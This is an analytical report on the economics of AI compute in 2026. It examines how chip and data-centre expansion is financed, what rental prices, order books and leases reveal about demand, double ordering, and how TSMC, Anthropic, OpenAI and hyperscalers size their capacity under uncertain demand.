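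Token use easily meets the first condition, since even Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in a year. The second condition is less certain, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have been cutting prices. Matsuoka also assumes slower capacity growth than in recent years. If capacity grew 2.2-fold a year, tokens would have to grow just over threefold a year to fill it, and buyers would still have to pay enough for them.

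### Who will lend the money

Until recently, the largest buyers could pay for AI equipment out of their earnings. In June, Epoch AI found that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If capex keeps growing 70% a year and their earnings don't, these companies will have to spend their savings, borrow or sell shares.

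Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied how Anthropic raised money for a $50 billion expansion that it announced in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion. Anthropic didn't need to have the money itself, because investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and if the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

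Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to about $29 billion. The lenders are in three groups:

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Broadcom |
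| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |

The data centres have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will lease it to Fluidstack, a computing infrastructure supplier, which will lease it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, still carries 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders see a real risk of delays or default.

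Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. The $4.5 billion of unguaranteed debt supports this conclusion, because its lenders accepted the risk that Anthropic would fail. Anthropic could also afford the higher rate they charged. If the A2 debt had also cost 8.5%, the extra interest would have been about $660 million a year, roughly 1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue.

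The guarantees protect lenders well if one developer fails, but less well if demand falls across the industry. Broadcom would have to pay when Anthropic could no longer afford its TPUs, and in a general slowdown Broadcom would probably be selling fewer of them to everyone else. The racks would also sell for less if many companies were selling at once.

The case study also can't show how much more investors would lend, because the whole package was about 5% of one year's AI capex. Suppose companies could pay for $1 trillion of equipment a year from their own cash, and this amount grew 20% a year. When capex reached $4.7 trillion a year, they could pay for about $1.7 trillion of it. Outside investors would have to provide the other $3 trillion a year, sixty times what they lent for Anthropic's expansion. Broadcom and its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, hope to finance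 more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would be over $760 billion in total.

Smaller companies already find money harder to get. In May, The Information reported that capital was replacing compute as the main bottleneck, and discussed the problem with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and have far less cash than the hyperscalers. The Information put the cost of the data centres that McKinsey projects for 2030 at close to $7 trillion.

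In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of accelerator spending, citing tighter financing and slower growth in net new annual recurring revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), a newsletter summary of the same forecast, ranks these two causes ahead of US politics. When revenue growth slows, developers have less of their own money to spend and find it harder to borrow, because lenders rely on future revenue for repayment.

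Anthropic raised money easily that month. It sold shares to the public for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for about $83 each, above the $70–78 range given two days earlier in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and opened 34% above that price. The company already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

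Even that much money wouldn't fund rapid growth for long without more revenue. Anthropic's compute spending was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter and has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $160 billion a year by the third quarter of 2027 and $640 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would stay ahead of compute spending. If quarterly revenue instead kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, annualized revenue would be about $154 billion in the third quarter of 2027, slightly less than compute spending.

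The limit on finance therefore differs between companies. SemiAnalysis kept its forecast of Anthropic's compute demand unchanged in December because the company had plenty of money after its share sale and was earning profits on inference. It was much more worried about OpenAI, which it thought could struggle to pay its debts by 2028 unless its business improved markedly. A much stronger model could still prevent this by winning back customers. Otherwise, SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI might buy less compute and start selling capacity it had already secured. Other developers could then rent that capacity instead of ordering new chips.

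## Why a shortage does not reveal how large demand is

If OpenAI started selling capacity it had already secured, the effect on chip orders would depend on how many other buyers were waiting for it. Sales figures can't show this, because in any period:

- sales = the smaller of supply and demand at the current price

If chipmakers can produce 10 million accelerators in a year, they sell 10 million whether buyers want 12 million or 100 million. Sales during a shortage therefore show how much was produced, so a forecaster who treats the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales as growth in demand may only be measuring how fast the factories have expanded.

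A price that moved freely would tell the two cases apart, because sellers with a long queue would raise it until the queue disappeared. If the price elasticity ε is constant, the rise they need is:

- new price ÷ current price = (demand ÷ supply)^(1/ε)

| Elasticity | New price if demand is 1.2 times supply | New price if demand is 10 times supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 100x |
| 1 | 1.2x | 10x |
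| 2 | 1.1x | 3.2x |

In practice, sellers don't raise prices enough to eliminate the queue. Nvidia's customers can wait up to a year for a system, so Nvidia must be charging less than the price that would clear the market. Many cloud customers pay a rate they agreed to years ago. ChatGPT subscribers pay the same monthly fee however scarce chips are, and OpenAI can ration use with limits instead. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that bottlenecks in memory, packaging and power also keep the industry from finding out sooner whether it has built too much.

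### What chip rents show

The hourly rent of an accelerator is the most useful price available because owners can change it from week to week. Rents for Nvidia's newer chips kept rising after the 30% increase in early 2026. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese report using Silicon Data's figures, says the spot rent of a B200 was 28% higher in November than in May.

That rise gives a rough estimate of how fast demand grew. If chip sales kept to their trend, the world's compute grew about 1.6-fold over those six months. For buyers to take that much more at a 28% higher rent, demand at any given rent must have grown by a factor of 1.6 × 1.28^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. That factor is 1.8 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 2.6 if it is 2. At that pace, demand would grow three- to sevenfold in a year. The true figure is probably towards the bottom of this range or below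 it, because rents for the older H100 and A100 rose less than those for the B200.

The calculation gives the growth of demand but not the number of buyers still waiting. At a rent that clears the market, nobody who is willing to pay it has to wait. Unmet demand exists only at the lower prices in long contracts, and those differ enormously from short-term prices. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected the prices that data-centre companies had disclosed:

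| Buyer's commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | about $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 |
| Initial period, then 90 days' notice | $22–50 million | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, as estimated by HSBC |
| 3 years | over $20 million | IREN's recent contracts |
| 5 years or more | $9.7–18.7 million | IREN with Microsoft and with Nvidia; Nscale's average |

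CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Their prices aren't strictly comparable, because the contracts cover different chips, date from different months and measure megawatts in different ways. Still, a buyer who needs chips immediately seems to pay two to four times as much per year as one who commits for five years.

One reason is that buyers and sellers expect the shortage to end. At Nscale's average of $13.45 million a year, five years cost about $67 million. If the first year is worth $40 million, the other four are worth less than $7 million each, which is below the $8.6 to $11.4 million a year needed to recover the cost of building the capacity. Some of this decline would happen even if the shortage did not change, because chips lose value as better ones appear. Silicon Data's figures have a similar pattern. The B200's spot rent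 rose 28%, while rent rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts.

Even the current rental price is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures from mid-October. Neoclouds' transactions averaged $2.74 an hour by one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. A forecaster who used advertised rates for one month and transactions for another could find a price change that didn't happen, or miss one that did, as large as the rise in the B200's rental price since May.

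In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) points out that chip rents have also risen while token prices have fallen, and concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. The two prices alone don't show this, because better software can let a chip produce enough extra tokens to more than make up for the lower price of each.

Phillips has better evidence on customers' spending. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the businesses using AI most heavily were slowing their spending fastest. AI developers can keep paying high rents for a while after their customers' spending slows, because investors supply some of their money. High rents therefore show what developers are willing to pay for compute, which may be more than their customers will eventually pay them.

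### Signs of a surplus in November

In late November the rental market began to look weaker. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic had returned rented chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

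These reports are compatible with Silicon Data's 28% rise, because the November average can be well above May's even if rents peaked in between. The weekly data are mixed. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the B200's rental price rose to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November, while the B300's fell to $10.85. Rents for the H100 and H200 also rose.

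The surplus may also have little to do with demand. Anthropic had said it would replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity under long contracts, so it could return chips to SpaceX while using more compute overall. Parekh thinks restrictions on Chinese AI companies' access to Nvidia chips may have made more of them available to American developers. A few weeks of lower rents aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from a real slowdown in demand. But if servers remain unsold for several months, chip sales will start to measure demand.

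### Waiting times, order books and leases

A long waiting time mostly reflects how long a shortage has lasted, so it is weak evidence of very high demand. Suppose a supplier makes 100 systems a month and receives orders for 120. The backlog grows by 20 orders a month, so after a year it reaches 240, and a new customer waits 2.4 months. If the supplier received 1,000 orders a month, the wait after a year would be nine years.

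Reported waits are much closer to the first case. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), a director at an equipment reseller said companies might wait 8 to 12 months for AI systems. Another reseller said that Dell and others quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had built up stock, could ship some models in about two weeks. These waits would be hard to explain if firm orders had been running at ten times production for a year. But they don't rule out very high demand, because some customers see the queue and never order.

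The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’* reports that Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data-centre networks, has sold out its next five years of production. Customers may want the same amount every year and have ordered early to be sure of getting it, so five years of orders don't mean that they want five times as much as Lumentum can make this year.

Leases are firmer evidence, because a tenant who signs one usually has to pay. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a headline figure of $1.3 trillion for leases signed in 2026, but they count only slightly under $1 trillion of that as binding, so tenants can apparently still cancel almost a quarter of the total. Binding leases show how much capacity AI companies expect to need and believe they can pay for, but those expectations can be wrong.

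### Nvidia's $100 billion gap

Nvidia has given the most specific public estimate of unmet demand. On its earnings call in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", but that Nvidia expected to grow only about 70% because its suppliers couldn't keep up. Martin takes her to mean that revenue would double. Analysts expected about $411 billion for the current financial year, so the two growth rates imply:

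- revenue if Nvidia could meet customers' forecasts = $411 billion × 2 = $822 billion
- revenue that Nvidia expects = $411 billion × 1.7 = $699 billion
- gap = $123 billion

Martin describes the gap more cautiously as over $100 billion. The gap is larger than Nvidia's second-quarter revenue, but it implies that demand is only 1.18 times supply (2 ÷ 1.7). If the customers' forecasts are accurate, an 18% increase in production would end Nvidia's shortage in 2027.

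These figures could be too low. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the same call that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher". Customers may also have forecast only as many chips as they expected to be able to get or supply with electricity. But a customer who wants a larger share of scarce chips has a reason to forecast high.

Other companies have described the shortage without saying how large it is. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in July that the company wouldn't be able to meet all its demand in 2026 or, he believed, in 2027, and called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking". Google said the same month that it was supply constrained. Michael Dell said in an interview that he expected the "structural shortage" to be "probably worse in 2027 than in 2026" (Burke 2026, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*).

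All these statements come from sellers, who benefit when others believe them. Talk of a shortage reassures shareholders about the companies' spending and encourages customers to commit early. It can also persuade TSMC and the memory companies to build more fabs. Dell added that his company tends to do better than its competitors when supplies are tight.

The statements may still be true, and some buyers have acted as if they were. Anthropic is unlikely to have bought so much expensive short-term compute in the third quarter if cheaper chips had been available. Its purchases show that the shortage was real but not how large it was, because they would look much the same whether unmet demand was 20% of supply or several times supply.

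### Double ordering

Buyers who expect rationing can order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the rest when one delivers. This practice, called double ordering, can turn a small shortage into a very large order book.

For example, ten buyers each need 100 chips, but the supplier can make only 800 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each buyer gets 80. In the next round, each orders 125, expecting to receive 80% of that. Everyone has done the same, so the supplier can now fill only 64% of each order, and in the round after that the buyers order even more:

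| Round | Order per buyer | Total orders | Share filled | Orders relative to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 1.25x |
| 2 | 125 | 1,250 | 64% | 1.6x |
| 4 | 195 | 1,953 | 41% | 2.4x |
| 10 | 745 | 7,451 | 11% | 9.3x |

By the tenth round, orders are more than nine times supply, although the buyers' needs haven't changed. If the supplier then raises its output by a quarter, everyone gets 100 chips and orders fall by 87%.

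Something like this happened to Cisco, the largest maker of internet networking equipment, in 2001. Parts were scarce in 2000 and customers faced long waits, so some ordered more than they needed. Cisco relied on those orders when it committed to buying parts. Its revenue in the quarter to January 2001 was $6.7 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. In the next quarter, revenue fell 30% to $4.7 billion, and Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory.

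Besides double ordering, Cisco faced a fall in real demand, because many of its customers were new telecommunications and internet companies that ran out of money at about the same time. Its orders had shown little sign of either problem.

On AI chips, Michael Dell says his company watches for double ordering and for equipment that customers aren't using, and "we don't see that". Dell deals directly with many of its customers, so it is well placed to notice idle equipment, but it is less able to tell whether a customer has placed the same order with a competitor.

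The terms of recent contracts are better evidence against duplicate orders. According to Cape Fear Advisors, IREN's customers have recently prepaid 45 to 55% of the cost of the GPUs. Microsoft's standard purchasing terms let it cancel an order without giving a reason, but its contract with IREN does not allow this. Few companies would order twice on these terms.

Buyers can still commit to more than they turn out to need. When they can't cancel, the surplus appears in the rental market instead of as a sudden fall in orders. There are some signs of this. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Meta has said it will sell its excess computing capacity, though the surplus might be temporary rather than a sign that it bought too much.

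Some customers are also ordering early. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs a company that resells Dell's equipment, told Burke that planning around the shortage was causing "some pull-forward spend". These customers do need the equipment, but their early purchases replace later ones. If a company moves half of next year's purchases into this year, a forecaster who extrapolates from this year's orders counts that half twice.

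There is little evidence of widespread double ordering, and most of the evidence for over-commitment concerns start-ups rather than the hyperscalers that buy most of the chips. Still, this evidence is enough to make order books an unreliable measure of how much compute buyers will use.

### Orders that Nvidia helps to finance

Nvidia has promised so much support to neoclouds that The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank. According to Parekh's October article, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments by July, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. It had also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in neoclouds.

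Nvidia's largest single loan guarantee covers $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, OpenAI promised to fill the campus only with Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). An order for that campus is evidence that OpenAI wants compute, but weaker evidence that it would have chosen Nvidia's chips or found lenders without Nvidia's help.

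This kind of support is most likely to inflate orders when other investors have declined to fund the customer. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Nvidia was in talks to back the neocloud Firmus after Firmus tried and failed to sell shares to the public. In the same article, Huang calls demand from neoclouds "off the charts".

Kress, who became interim chief executive in November, said that month that the guarantee for OpenAI's campus would apply only once financing, land, power and equipment purchases were under way. This should keep Nvidia from guaranteeing projects that are still only plans. But it doesn't show that lenders would finance these projects without the guarantee, since they may lend only because they expect it.

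Most of Nvidia's sales don't depend on such support, since hyperscalers have mostly paid with their own cash. A reseller also told Martin that his customers' demand was "nonstop" even without financial help. But Nvidia's support could matter a lot for growth, since it is meant to broaden access to compute, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026).

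Nvidia's promises to buy capacity also let a neocloud order chips before it knows whether anyone else will want them, and Nvidia records the same sale whether or not anyone does. Cape Fear Advisors report that Nvidia had $36 billion of commitments behind AI clouds in July, and that the clouds can stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to others at better rates. The promises cost Nvidia little during a shortage, because the clouds can find other customers, but in a surplus Nvidia would have to rent back its own chips.

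## How companies choose capacity when demand is unknown

Nvidia's promises to neoclouds move the risk of idle capacity from one company to another but don't remove it. Somebody has to carry this risk, because companies must order fabs, buildings and chips before they know how many tokens customers will buy. Supply later in the decade will therefore depend on how much demand today's builders expect and on what each would lose by guessing wrong.

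### The newsvendor rule

A newsvendor has to buy her papers in the morning, before she knows how many people will want one. She misses the profit on every extra paper she could have sold if she buys too few, and loses what she paid for the leftovers if she buys too many. Economists use her problem as a model for decisions about how much to stock or build when demand is uncertain.

Let s be the cost of being one unit short and i the cost of one idle unit. Another unit of capacity saves the builder s if demand turns out to be greater than capacity, and costs i if it doesn't. The builder should keep adding capacity until the two balance:

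- s × chance that demand exceeds capacity = i × chance that it doesn't

The two chances add up to 1, which gives the newsvendor rule:

- chance that demand is no greater than capacity = s ÷ (s + i)

Suppose demand for AI compute in some future year will be between 10 and 100 times today's, with an even spread on a logarithmic scale. Growth of 10 to 32 times is then as likely as growth of 32 to 100 times. If the rule gives a chance of F, the builder should build for 10 × 10^F times today's demand:

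| Cost of shortage : cost of idleness | Chance that capacity is enough | Build for | Average idle capacity | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 63x | 27x | 3x |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 32x | 6x | 14x |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 16x | 0.6x | 24x |

All three builders have the same forecast, but one builds four times as much as another. An outsider who mistook the most cautious builder's plans for its forecast would think it expected 16-fold growth, but its forecast averages 39-fold growth.

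An accelerator needs every input, so the company most worried about idle capacity can limit how much the whole industry produces. If the foundry builds for 16x and the cloud companies build for 63x, the industry gets 16x, and there is an 80% chance of a shortage even though no company has made a mistake.

The rule assumes that leftovers are worthless, which is true of newspapers but not of fabs, because a builder with twice the capacity it needs can wait for demand to catch up. That takes about nine months if demand grows 2.5-fold a year, but almost four years if it grows 20% a year. Unused capacity therefore costs little if growth continues and a lot if it stops, and the builder has to guess which will happen.

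### The cost of an idle fab

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that TSMC has been slowing the whole AI industry. TSMC's capital expenditure rose sharply in 2021 but fell in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's launch, while cloud companies were starting to spend much more. Fabs take years to build, so he blames that decline for the present shortage.

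Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from buildings and machines, and these costs stay the same when orders fall. Excess capacity would also weaken TSMC's power to set prices for years. If TSMC builds too little, its customers bear most of the cost, in revenue they could have earned with more chips. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that month that he was "very nervous" about AI demand and that careless investment would be "a big disaster".

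A simple version of the newsvendor rule gives a different answer. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张. A wafer that sells for $100 therefore earns TSMC $66, while an unsold one costs it at most $34. Under the rule, TSMC should build enough capacity to have a 66% chance of meeting all demand, which means building for 46x, well above the middle of the range.

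But a shortage costs TSMC less than $66 per wafer if the customer waits. On TSMC's July call, Wei said that moving to another foundry takes about five years, so most customers have little choice but to wait. If three quarters of the orders TSMC can't fill come back later, the loss per missing wafer falls to about $16, and the rule gives 21x. Including the effect of a surplus on prices would lower that figure further.

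This is why Thompson thinks customers can't persuade TSMC to build more just by asking. If they could take their orders to Samsung or Intel, TSMC would lose those sales permanently and would have a reason to build closer to 46x.

### TSMC's side

TSMC defends its capacity decisions by arguing that its customers' plans can't all come true. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose five AI companies each expect to win 40% of the same market. Each plan may be sensible, but together the companies would order enough chips for a market twice as large as the real one. TSMC supplies nearly all of these companies, so it is in a better position than any of them to notice that their plans add up to too much.

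TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks that data centres will be ready for the chips. In October it said it had also considered its customers' finances and still found that demand exceeded supply. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. A dip would matter a lot to TSMC because its new fabs might open during it.

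TSMC also doesn't seem to be holding back supply to raise prices. Wei joked that he was jealous of the memory companies' margins, but said he didn't want to impose sudden four- or fivefold price increases that would squeeze customers out of the market.

TSMC's investment plans have grown since Thompson wrote. It plans to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, and is considering Texas as well as Arizona. It expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, in 2027. It is also adding 3-nanometre fabs, although it has rarely expanded a process that had reached its planned capacity. According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year.

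TSMC's investment is rising only slightly faster than its revenue. The midpoint of its 2026 capital budget is $62 billion, up 51% from $41 billion in 2025, while Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a forecast of 44% revenue growth. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* says the company has spent around 30% of its revenue on capital expenditure over the past three years. TSMC's results and guidance imply about 35% for 2026.

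Wei said that chipmaking tools had also become more expensive, so part of the additional money buys no additional capacity. He gave rising demand as the main reason for July's budget increase, and Morningstar also saw the increase as a response to the cloud companies' higher budgets for 2027. TSMC's spending seems to follow its customers' plans with some delay, so if customers cut those plans, TSMC could scale back the fabs due at the end of the decade.

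Some signs suggest that competition now matters more to TSMC. In October Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, provided TSMC ran the factory. Thompson would expect this, but stronger demand would explain it just as well.

### Anthropic's caution and OpenAI's early deals

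Developers face a similar choice about how much compute to reserve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his caution in an interview reported by Fortune in February (2026). Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion, so two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. Data-centre capacity takes one or two years to arrange, so it has to be ordered before revenue is known. If he ordered $1 trillion of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

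The possible errors are much larger than that. Revenue after two years would be $250 billion if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth arrived a year late.

The newsvendor rule assumes that every idle unit costs the same, which isn't true when a company could go bankrupt. An unused data centre reduces a hyperscaler's profit, but for a young company with thin reserves, one more idle unit can cause insolvency and the loss of the whole business. Amodei could therefore believe that tenfold growth was quite likely and still be right not to order enough compute to meet it.

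OpenAI took more risk. In early 2026, Patel said that it had signed five-year contracts with many suppliers, including SoftBank Energy, which had never built a data centre. For about four months, many suppliers refused to sign because they doubted that OpenAI could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. According to The Decoder, Amodei suggested that OpenAI didn't really understand the risks it was taking.

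Anthropic's revenue then grew much faster than its compute. According to Patel, the company had to turn to suppliers it would previously have avoided, or let cloud companies run its models on their own chips and share the revenue. He had seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a market price of around $2 in 2024.

A developer that can always buy more compute later loses only the difference in price when it reserves too little. If compute reserved early costs E, compute bought late costs L and unused compute is worth nothing, the newsvendor rule becomes:

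- chance that demand is no greater than the amount reserved = (L − E) ÷ L

With the same range of demand as before, the results are:

| Price of late compute relative to early | Chance that the reservation is enough | Reserve for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 17% | 15x |
| 2x | 50% | 32x |
| 4x | 75% | 56x |

At the prices Patel described, Anthropic's caution cost it little, but it became expensive later in the year, when short contracts cost roughly two to four times as much as five-year ones. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter carried that premium, the same compute would have cost between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion under long contracts. This comparison leaves out the customers Anthropic couldn't serve at all. Companies that order late also can't always get more supply, as Google found when it asked TSMC for more wafers.

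Patel thought Anthropic had made a bad mistake, but he still expected both developers to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, with OpenAI slightly ahead. If that forecast is right, OpenAI's early deals did more to lower the price of its compute than to increase the amount. By December, his firm was more worried about OpenAI's ability to pay its debts. Anthropic had meanwhile become a much bolder buyer, with commitments of about $900 billion.

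One year of results isn't enough to show which approach was better. If Anthropic's coding agents had sold less well and it had ordered capacity as boldly as OpenAI did, it might have gone bankrupt.

### Why hyperscalers build more

Hyperscalers have stronger reasons to build for the upper part of the range. They can use spare accelerators to choose which posts and ads to show, and their other businesses can absorb a loss. If they build too little, customers may move to a rival cloud and stay there. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Stratechery, said that Meta keeps building for what it considers an aggressive assumption and then finds it could profitably use more compute than it has.

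The investor David Cahn, in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, described the same behaviour when the H100 was still Nvidia's main product. Cloud companies bought large numbers of chips early because they were afraid of falling behind one another, even though the cheapest plan would have been to put up buildings and buy chips only as customers arrived. Cahn also correctly predicted that TSMC would build less than Nvidia and other chip companies asked for.

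Hyperscalers can commit to some inputs before others. Patel says that a large part of Google's 2026 spending goes on deposits for gas turbines it will need in 2028 and 2029. If a lack of power would cost Google ten times as much as an unused deposit, then under the rule it should reserve turbines for 81x. It might still order chips for only 32x, because idle chips cost much more than unused deposits. A forecaster who counts turbine orders may therefore overestimate how many chips Google expects to need.

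Companies could become less willing to build even if the demand forecast stayed the same. A company that buys chips with borrowed money has more to lose if the chips sit idle, and the largest buyers were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Cahn warned that if the large technology companies pulled back, orders would fall steeply throughout the supply chain.

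### Prepayments and minimum payments

Customers can persuade a cautious supplier to build more by taking on some of its risk. Suppose a supplier builds for 16x because it would lose four times as much on an idle unit as on a missing one. If customers agree to cover three quarters of the loss on each idle unit by paying in advance, the two losses become equal and the supplier builds for 32x, doubling its capacity even though nobody's demand forecast has changed.

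Cahn describes a milder version of this. Makers of generators, transformers and cooling equipment found the cloud companies' orders hard to believe and didn't want to double their factories, so the cloud companies promised to buy several years of output.

Prepayment protects the supplier only up to the amount paid, and it requires customers with spare cash. It also gives the supplier less reason to check whether its customers' plans can all succeed. If TSMC's customers had paid for its fabs in advance, Wei would have had less need to discount their forecasts.

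Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimums at $276.2 billion in total, with $121.3 billion due to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so they still bear the risk of construction delays.

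Fixed commitments helped Anthropic while demand was growing faster than expected. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that its compute and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue outgrew the capacity it had committed to. But if revenue had been half as large, the same costs would have been 110% of revenue.

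The protection fails if the contract is easy to leave. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of a contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Three years of payments at that rate come to $45 billion. But either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion was certain at any time. An analyst who counted all $45 billion would have overstated committed demand twelvefold.

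Even when a customer can't exit a contract, the supplier gets paid only if the customer has the money. Anthropic's own customers have committed to little future spending. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave at short notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, or 4 cents for every dollar it owes the three cloud providers in minimum payments. It is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts with a fixed minimum.

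If Anthropic's customers leave, much of the loss will fall on companies further up the supply chain. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Other companies own the assets and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so someone will have to find a use for the power after the first chip leases end.

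### Guarantees and supplier loans

Broadcom's guarantee moved most of the risk of Anthropic's TPU debt from lenders to Broadcom. According to Forkast, it worked well enough for the companies to plan another $36 billion deal like it. In a different arrangement, J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit for a seven-month-old start-up, which means the bank has to pay if the start-up doesn't.

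Guarantees also make interest rates a poorer guide to expected demand, because a low rate on guaranteed debt shows that lenders trust the guarantor. Cahn noticed that many investors who lent money for GPUs thought of themselves as lending to large technology companies. They had little reason to study whether anyone would rent the chips.

Some suppliers go further and lend the money themselves. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A billion dollars of rent deferred for five years at 9% would grow to $1.54 billion. Deferring payment allows more time for demand to grow, but leaves Anthropic with a larger debt if it doesn't. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that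 money when it needs it most. Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't finance its customers or their customers.

### A second supplier

To fix the shortage, Thompson proposes that chip companies help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative to TSMC. The new competitor would add capacity, and the threat of losing orders would push TSMC to build more.

No single customer has much reason to be the first to use a second foundry. It would have to adapt its chip to a different process, which takes years, and its product might be worse than those of competitors who stayed with TSMC. All customers would benefit from the competition between foundries, including those that had paid nothing towards it. Thompson thinks a continuing shortage could cost hyperscalers hundreds of billions of dollars in lost revenue, which he considers enough to justify paying for a second foundry, but he doesn't estimate what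 one would cost.

Packaging is easier to divide between suppliers. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth and that he welcomed Intel's rival method, since any chip Intel packages can still be made on a TSMC wafer.

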